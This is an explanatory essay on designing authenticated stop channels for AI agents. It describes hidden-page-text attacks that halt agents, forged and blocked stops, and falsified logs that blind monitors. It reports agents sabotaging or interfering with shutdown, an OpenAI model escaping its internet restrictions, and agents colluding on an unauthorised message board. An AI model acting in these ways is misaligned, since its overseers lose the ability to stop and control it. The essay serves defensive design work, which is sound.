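Website owners might want a text that stops AI agents from misusing their sites. In *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent*, Lee and Park (2025) tried to do this by hiding a message in a site's pages. Human visitors don't see the message, but an agent that extracts the page's text does. The message describes the agent's activity as harmful or unauthorised, in the hope that the model's safety training will make it refuse to continue.

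The AutoGuard system writes the message by trial and error. One model drafts it, an agent attempts a malicious task on the page, and another model judges whether the agent refused. After two failures, the first model rewrites the message. The system moves on to the next malicious request after three successes and gives up on a request after ten attempts.

Lee and Park tested the finished messages on imitation websites, with 110 trials for most combinations of model and task. Without a message, almost no agent stopped. On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a plain order to refuse stopped about 1 percent of attempts to collect personal data, a legal-style warning stopped 6 percent, and AutoGuard's message stopped 89 percent. Results for other agents varied widely.

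| Agent | Collecting personal data | Writing divisive replies | Looking for security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 98% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 14% | 94% |
| ChatGPT agent | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of around 90 percent on GPT-5, but the three results average 63 percent. The figures for ChatGPT agent, a commercial product, come from only ten trials per task, all with a direct request. The other agents also received requests that disguised their purpose, which should have made those agents harder to stop. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

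ChatGPT agent's low scores show a more lasting problem. As models get better at ignoring instructions from strangers, a stranger's stop signal becomes less reliable. The agent has defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page to take control of an agent, and these defences treated AutoGuard's message as an attack. In some trials the agent paused and asked its user whether to continue, but a malicious user only has to agree.

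Anyone who can add text to a page, perhaps in a comment, could also try to stop an agent doing permitted work with such a message. Lee and Park's success rate counts only malicious tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the message would stop permitted work. They also assume that the malicious user doesn't know about the message. A user who knew could filter it out, though Lee and Park suggest hiding copies in several places to make this harder. A hidden message may help a website keep agents out, but an agent's owner needs a stop signal that works on that agent and that other people can't send.

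### A missed stop at OpenAI

Stop signals that don't pass through the model's text can still fail. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the company's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI expects its teams to pause flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm.

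In November OpenAI announced a central service called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job gets an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Control Room refuses once a monitor or a researcher has ordered a stop. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own program, because OpenAI considers those programs too varied and too often changed to carry critical protections.

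If OpenAI's Control Room becomes unavailable, the models refuse all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already covered research on the most advanced models and would extend to the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

Like a heartbeat signal, the design lets a job run only while its permission is renewed, so it has the same weakness to false stops. An attacker who overloaded Control Room could halt research across the company without forging a command, much as a faulty central component halted trains throughout Germany.

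### Blocked and outdated revocations

The monitor's order to Control Room works the opposite way, because the job stops only if the order arrives. Blocking that order would leave the job authorised unless Control Room also treats silence from the monitor as a reason to stop, so the same system can fail safely at one link and dangerously at the next.

A stop order that arrives may still take effect late. Control Room's software stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, so a job can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. Many online services keep permissions much longer. If a service accepts a login token for an hour without checking whether anyone has revoked it, an agent that sends one request every two seconds could make up to 1,800 requests after the token is revoked.

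| How long an old permission works | Requests after the stop, at most |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | About 17 |
| 5 minutes | 150 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 |

These requests correspond to the distance a vehicle travels after its last heartbeat. A vehicle's braking distance is roughly the same each time, but one request may harmlessly read a page and the next may delete a database.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. In September, the delay came from the missing automatic stop and the confusion that followed. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often false alerts have stopped a job. The job's program may also keep running after it loses access to the model, and it could then finish carrying out instructions the model had already written.

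### False logs

A monitor is a kind of sensor, and at OpenAI it is a second model that watches the first, according to The Insider. If someone alters the records it reads so that dangerous work looks normal, the monitor will not send a stop order, just as Stuxnet's recorded values kept the alarms at Natanz silent. Someone could also make harmless work look dangerous, in which case OpenAI's 30-minute rule may lead staff to pause that work.

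The monitor sends its stop order outside the agent's text stream, but some of its evidence may come from that stream. A web page that the agent copies into its notes can therefore also reach the monitor. Before May 2026, a page containing Anthropic's test string might have halted a monitor built on Claude while an agent built on another company's model kept running.

Across the routes, the five attacks could work as follows.

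| Attack | False stop | Missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | A stop text in a web page, or a command from a stolen administrator account | A fake notice that an alert was a false alarm |
| Replay | A stop text that returns with the saved conversation | An old login token that a service still accepts |
| Jamming | Overloading a service that has to approve each request | Blocking a stop order before it reaches that service |
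| Tampering with the controller | Changing the harness so that it cancels tasks | Changing the harness so that it ignores cancellations |
| False sensor data | Logs that make harmless work look dangerous | Logs that make dangerous work look harmless |

An attacker can plant the stop text in the first two rows with access only to a page or file that the agent will read. The other attacks all require more access to the owner's systems, in most cases a stolen login, access to the network or control over the records.

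### An agent that can reach its own stop channel

Unlike a crane, an AI agent with access to files, accounts and messaging tools might be able to read and change its own stop channel. An agent that can write to its own log could remove the entry that would have triggered a stop. One that can create keys could make a spare before an administrator revokes the original. If an agent uses an employee's account, its messages carry valid credentials, so authentication doesn't reveal the problem. Ukrainian substations similarly could not have recognised false orders sent from the power company's own control software.

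An agent may work around a stop signal without fearing being switched off, because a revoked key can look to it like any other access error. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but a newer one often kept looking for a way around it. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who formerly led work on machine learning ethics at X, says in Zee News' *AI goes rogue* that systems trained to complete goals may treat an instruction to stop as one more obstacle.

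In a September 2026 study of 17 models, agents in controlled tests interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. The August 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes agents in a cyber test that took unsanctioned action against real people, including one that used fake identities to try to get malicious code approved.

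Agents can also help each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If one agent in such a group is stopped, the others still have whatever information it shared. Homeland Security Newswire therefore recommends "stand-down drills" to check that every agent in a group has lost access and stopped work. A test of a single agent would miss another agent taking over its task.

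### Copies, restarts and orders already sent

Cutting the power to a crane stops that crane, but software can run in many places at once. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* distinguishes between a business stopping its own AI service and stopping every copy of a model. Revoking the owner's keys has no effect on a copy that someone has made on a computer outside the owner's control.

Software is easy to restart, so many false stops do less harm than in a chemical plant, where shutdown and start-up strain the equipment. But this also makes real stops easier to undo. Companies often run software that automatically restarts failed programs, and it may treat a deliberately stopped agent as a crash. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a switch that ends an agent's process, blocks it from starting again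 and cuts its network access.

The safe state is also often harder to define for an AI agent. If an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. Halting it halfway through an update of customer records may leave some changed and others not. A false stop at that moment could do more harm than letting the agent finish, much as cutting the power to a lifting magnet drops its load. But most AI tasks, such as drafting a report, have no such critical moment and can be stopped at any time.

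### Is ordinary account security enough?

Few forged stops against AI systems have been documented. The best-known method used a string that no longer works, and one account of its effects is unverified. NDTV's report on the September failure at OpenAI doesn't suggest that anyone sabotaged the stop.

For many organisations, the lack of a usable stop may be a more urgent problem than an attack on one. Financial Express describes a paper in which Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable stop in about 80 percent. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical, so better authentication would not have supplied it.

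Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, says in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that existing cyber defences still work against AI agents, although attacks will come faster. He considers a universal off switch nearly impossible today and advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's agents out. Chowdhury argues that calls for a big off switch distract from a structural fault in how companies set up agents, giving them tools and credentials they don't need. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similarly conventional advice. SC Media UK lists a separate identity for each agent, limited credentials that expire quickly, and network connections that stay closed unless the agent needs them.

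These measures would address much of the risk. An outsider who can't log in can't cancel a task or close an account, and credentials that expire after five minutes limit the damage from a blocked revocation. An agent without permission to create keys or edit logs also has fewer ways to interfere with its own stop. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Separate identities help with that.

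Account security does little to prevent text from halting an AI agent, because the agent reads the web pages it visits, and the author of a page needs no login to the agent's system. It also can't prevent a monitor from misjudging a misleading record. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because an agent halted by planted text can look as if it has crashed.

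## What would an authenticated stop channel for an AI system need?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, describes an AI agent that obeyed a stop order from a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. An authenticated stop channel would have rejected that order. It must also accept the real owner's order when the owner is in a hurry, has lost a key or can't reach the network, which is harder to design.

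### Requirements from the industrial record

Each of these requirements answers a failure in an industrial system.

| Requirement | Industrial failure | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate every message, not only the connection | TETRA radios prove their identity when they join a network, but the network doesn't verify each later message | Every stop order and every permission to continue carries its own code or signature |
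| Prove that the message is new | Crane receivers obeyed recorded commands | Each message names one task and one time, so an old "carry on" is worthless |
| Keep the path out of the agent's reach | At Petro Rabigh, one workstation led to both the ordinary controls and the safety controllers | The agent's accounts can't change the stop service, its records or its keys |
| Renew keys | Some Polish wind and solar farms still used factory passwords | Keys expire on staggered dates, and someone checks that the new ones work |
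| Protect the sender's computer | In October 2022, attackers sent orders from a Ukrainian power company's own control software | A second person confirms far-reaching orders on a separate computer |
| Get confirmation from the thing stopped | A robot's screen showed "motors off" while the motors were on | The services that the agent uses report that its requests have ceased |
| Test regularly | Germany's railway radio had working backups that never took over | Staff stop real agents on a schedule, including through the fallback |

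The stop path must be out of the agent's reach, so written instructions can't be the main stop. Perez cites experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ordered 13 models to allow a shutdown. Some sabotaged it in up to 97 percent of runs to finish their task. Most resisted more often when the order was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over what a user types. These were artificial tests, and nobody knows how often models resist in ordinary use, but an instruction that a model may override can't serve as a safety device.

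A stop can instead act on the harness, which carries out the model's requests, but the harness may not stop properly either. In *Stop Means Stop*, an independent preprint, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks. In five of them, an action could go ahead while a parallel action in the same step was waiting for a person's approval. This happened 215 times in 1,200 runs with live models. Some frameworks also reported a task as cancelled before its last action had taken effect. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every outside action must pass. It blocked all the failures he had measured, as long as the agent had no other way out. A forgotten login would give the agent another way out, much as a router's forgotten administration page let attackers into a Polish heat and power plant.

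### Has the agent really stopped?

A receipt for a stop order proves only that the order arrived. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), a paper on the gateways between agents and their tools, makes this distinction in its title. Suppose an agent can use a mailbox, a database and a payment service. Its owner orders a stop at 14:03:05, and the harness replies "stopped". A better confirmation would come from the three services, each giving the time of the last request it accepted. If the payment service accepted one at 14:03:20, staff would know which payment to check.

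If the services log no requests at all, the agent may have stopped, or it may be idle or working under another account. Staff can test the revoked key by sending a harmless request with it. A refusal shows that the key no longer works, but the agent may still have another.

A stop also has to last. In July 2013, a railway engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec, relying partly on air brakes that needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Firefighters shut the locomotive down to put out a fire, the pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, where 47 people died. Perez uses the disaster to argue that rules on stopping must cover the state a halted system is left in. A stop on an agent is similarly fragile if it depends on a program that someone may later restart. The service should store the stop as a lasting record that only an authorised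 person can remove.

### A genuine stop with an expired key

The main objection to these checks, as on the railways, is that each one adds a way for a genuine stop to fail. Suppose an engineer sees an agent deleting customer records and orders it to stop, but the stop service rejects the order because her key has expired. The agent's own permissions are still valid, so it keeps deleting records even though every part of the security has worked as designed.

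When the service refuses a stop order, it should at least tell the sender immediately and alert someone else, because a refused order means either an attack or an emergency.

The company could also let a key halt a single agent for, say, 30 days after the key's expiry date, but not start an agent or change its settings. An employee who left last week could then cause a false stop, but the record would show whose key was used. A key reported stolen should lose this privilege at once.

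Giving keys to more people helps most when the keys fail independently. Suppose three people are on call and each has a 1 in 100 chance of holding an unusable key. If the failures are independent, all three keys fail in one emergency in a million. If one failure in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a missed renewal of the company's main certificate, all three fail in about one emergency in a thousand. Staggered expiry dates and keys from two separate systems reduce that risk.

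The last resort should need no digital key. On a company's own premises, someone can pull a network cable or cut the power. Staff can't physically reach an agent in a rented data centre, so the owner needs an arrangement with the provider, perhaps a telephone line with a call back to a registered number. This is slower and open to deception, so staff should practise it.

The objection is strongest against a channel with one key, one sender and no fallback. It is much weaker if the agent also needs regularly renewed permission to keep running, because a failed key then halts the agent, just as losing the heartbeat signal stops a machine. In the example, a colleague with access to the renewal service could end the deletions without a valid stop key by switching the service off, but this would also halt every other agent that depends on it.

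### Should protection grow with reach?

A company could also avoid many failed stops by authenticating only the orders that can do widespread damage. An order to halt thousands of machines would need strong proof of who sent it, but anyone beside a single machine could press its stop button.

Older technologies partly follow this rule. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, which stops only that escalator. In California refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit gives the order. On current railway carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

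Stop signals that anyone can send attract abuse, but they cause less disruption when each signal has limited reach. Perez reports that Greater Anglia, a British train operator, counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Anyone could also trigger Poland's radio-stop, but there one transmission could halt every train in range.

People may hesitate to press a stop button even when it requires no authentication. In February 2026, an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Requiring a login on such a button would add an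 obstacle to using it when people already fail to press it.

Perez imagines a similar problem with AI, in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person present is a child with no account. The oven needs a switch that works without one. For AI systems more generally, a scheme based on reach might look like this:

| What the order halts | Who may send it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One device on site | Anyone present | None, apart from having to reach the button |
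| One agent's task | Its user or a colleague on duty | An ordinary login, with recently expired keys accepted |
| All of a company's agents | One authorised person for ten minutes, two for longer | Signed orders from separate computers |
| A model that many companies use, or thousands of chips | Named officials of the provider or a public authority | Several signatures, a public record and a way to appeal |

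One person can start the ten-minute pause alone because a second person's approval takes time. If that approval took ten minutes, 1,000 agents each making one request a second would make 600,000 requests before it arrived. The pause prevents those requests, and a forged pause halts the company for only ten minutes. The service would have to refuse repeated pauses from the same key, or an attacker could keep the company halted as easily as they could a crane.

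The number of agents a stop signal halts is an imperfect measure of the harm it can do. Halting one agent that controls a water plant may do far more harm than halting 1,000 that draft reports. The harm from stops that each halt only a few agents can also add up. If anyone can trigger these stops over a network, one attacker can trigger a thousand of them, so a stop that anyone may use should require physical presence.

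For the most far-reaching stop orders, authentication can't settle who is entitled to give them. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order but not its origin. A digital signature would have proved that the order came from the Commerce Department, but not that the department had good reason to give it. The episode also suggests that a far-reaching stop channel should be able to cut off some users or tasks without affecting the rest.

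### Permissions that expire

If an agent's permissions expire unless renewed, a stop takes effect even if the order never reaches the agent. Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds and the agent renews it every 20 seconds. When the renewal service receives a stop order, it refuses further renewals, and the agent loses its permission within 60 seconds.

The same rule halts agents when the service breaks down. Agents that were about to renew stop first, after 40 seconds, and those that had just renewed stop last, after 60. In general, if a permission lasts *V* and agents renew it every *R*, a blocked stop takes effect within *V*, and an outage starts causing false stops after *V* − *R*.

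| Permission lasts | Renewed every | Blocked stop takes effect within | Outage starts halting agents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 100 seconds | 5 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 40 minutes |

More frequent renewal helps only a little. If agents renewed a 60-second permission every 5 seconds, they could keep running through a 55-second outage of the service instead of a 40-second one, but renewal traffic would quadruple. They could never outlast an outage longer than the permission itself, so no setting allows both a quick stop and a long outage. A five-minute permission is a common compromise. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes five minutes as a default, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests about the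 same but warns that each renewal adds delay.

Deochake built a faster version for agents that create sub-agents (*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, 2026). The parent agent issues a signed heartbeat every 10 seconds, and a sub-agent must show a recent one whenever it uses a service. The service checks the signature and age without contacting a central server. Heartbeats are valid for 30 seconds, but the system counts time in 10-second steps, so a sub-agent can keep working for up to 40 seconds after its parent stops. The longest measured delay was 39.2 seconds.

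In another test, with shorter limits, Deochake shut down the parent of five working sub-agents. The sub-agents made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in about 45 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for almost another hour. Deochake also planted text telling a sub-agent to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but the services refused all ten attempts.

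In a simulation that lost 10 percent of heartbeats at random, the system refused only 0.15 percent of legitimate requests, though bursts of interference would cause more false stops. The system also depends on accurate clocks. If a service's clock is 30 seconds behind, the 40 seconds become 70, and if it is ahead, the service may refuse agents that should be working.

Someone who stole the parent's signing key could forge heartbeats until every service received notice that the key was no longer valid. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware. As on a power company's control computer, this only prevents copying, and a misbehaving parent that nobody had managed to shut down could still use the key. A service outside the agents' control should therefore issue the first heartbeat in the chain.

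Seconds are also a poor measure of the harm software can do. Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that a 60-second delay in revoking access can allow about 6,000 unauthorised calls. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes limiting the number of operations instead. If a permission covered 60 seconds or 50 operations, whichever ran out first, a blocked stop could let through at most 50 operations. But an agent making 100 calls a second would have to renew its permission twice a second, and an outage would halt it almost at once. A company could reserve the strictest limit for irreversible actions, requiring a new permission for each payment or deletion but letting the agent read documents on a permission that lasts an hour.

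### Who should choose the expiry time?

Left to itself, the company that runs the agents is likely to choose permissions that last too long, because it bears the harm from false stops while customers or strangers may bear the harm from late ones.

Suppose the renewal service fails for ten minutes twice a year. With one-minute permissions, each outage costs the company $5,000 in lost work, or $10,000 a year. One-hour permissions outlast the outages and avoid this loss. But suppose a stop order also fails to reach an agent once in ten years, and the longer permission lets the agent keep working for an extra 59 minutes. If the agent does $1,000 of harm a minute, the extra time adds an average of $5,900 a year, so the one-hour permission is cheaper. At $10,000 a minute, it adds $59,000 a year and the one-minute permission is cheaper. The two cost the same when the harm is about $1,700 a minute.

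The figure of one failure in ten years is the weakest in this calculation, because an attacker can block a stop order exactly when it is needed. The calculation also gives a stranger's losses the same weight as the company's, which the company has little reason to do.

In Deochake's design, the service that receives a request checks the heartbeat's age, so each service could set its own limit. A bank might accept only heartbeats up to 30 seconds old for payments, while a library catalogue might accept ones up to an hour old. Where a false stop can also hurt people, as with an agent that schedules hospital treatment, those who depend on the agent should also have a say in the limit. A regulator could set a maximum age for irreversible actions and leave the rest to the parties.

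### Revoking an agent's identity

Stopping one agent may not stop the agents it has delegated work to. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation "largely unsolved" where agents pass on tokens that services can check offline, because there is no clear mechanism for passing a revocation down the chain. It points to the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a protocol that lets identity providers tell other services about a revocation almost immediately, but an attacker who blocks that message causes a missed stop. Expiring permissions are a useful backstop, just as a crane's heartbeat signal backs up its stop button.

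The Cloud Security Alliance describes revocation at four levels: one token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task, or a whole chain of delegation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar power in contracts. Revoking an agent's authority would cancel every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, and the revocation document would determine the legal status of anything the agent tried afterwards. This could settle liability, but a service that hasn't received the revocation may still carry out a request.

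Standards are at an early stage. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* cites two 2026 drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. One covers revoking all of a user's tokens at once, and the other covers certificates for agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that websites can get free certificates from Let's Encrypt, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. A technical standard won't fill that gap. The paper adds that short-lived credentials are a poor fit for long-running agents. A company can issue identities to its own agents, so the missing issuer matters mainly when agents from different organisations deal with each other.

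### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers propose building expiring permissions into the chips that run AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "controllable pause button", because governments could halt large projects by refusing to renew their licences.

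The pause could be slow to take effect. For example, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 11.6 days to use up a licence for 10²¹ operations. An idle chip would keep its licence indefinitely, and an owner with a stock of unused licences could continue for longer. This delay might be acceptable for a training run that lasts months, but it would be too long to stop an agent that is already deleting files.

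Forged licences are another risk because they would let chips keep running after a regulator refused renewal. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes adding licences to existing chips through a firmware update. The chips would need to verify new firmware, reject older versions and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Some attacks would remain possible, but they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

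Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure, and notes that Nvidia processors are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the post appeared while American lawmakers were considering a bill that would require location tracking in chips and could allow remote kill switches.

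Nvidia's point about a single failure is sound, although the company has a commercial interest in selling chips without such controls. If one authority could switch off every chip, an attacker who stole its key could do the same, and Germany's railway outage shows how far the failure of one central component can spread. The objection applies less to a published licensing scheme that covers only large data centres, with several issuers and licences long enough to outlast an outage. That scheme would not affect medical scanners, but customers would still need someone else's permission to use their own hardware.

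Nvidia's more recent work suggests that it objects mainly to outside control. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Nvidia's Sentry design monitors agents from hardware separate from the computer running them. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. The design would meet the requirement for a path outside the agent's reach if the claim holds up in independent tests.

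### What the EU's AI Act asks

Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). The rule applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so it doesn't cover every AI agent. Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it when they have reason to think it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

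Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires high-risk systems to be robust against faults, which providers may achieve with backups and fail-safe plans. These systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses and alter their use, output or performance.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

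Perez criticises the AI Act for not specifying who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. He found binding stopping requirements in only seven of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. The AI Act also sets no maximum delay for a stop and does not explicitly require the order to be authenticated. A provider could meet Article 14 with a button that any logged-in overseer can press, but might still breach Article 15 if an outsider could forge the button's signal or disable it.
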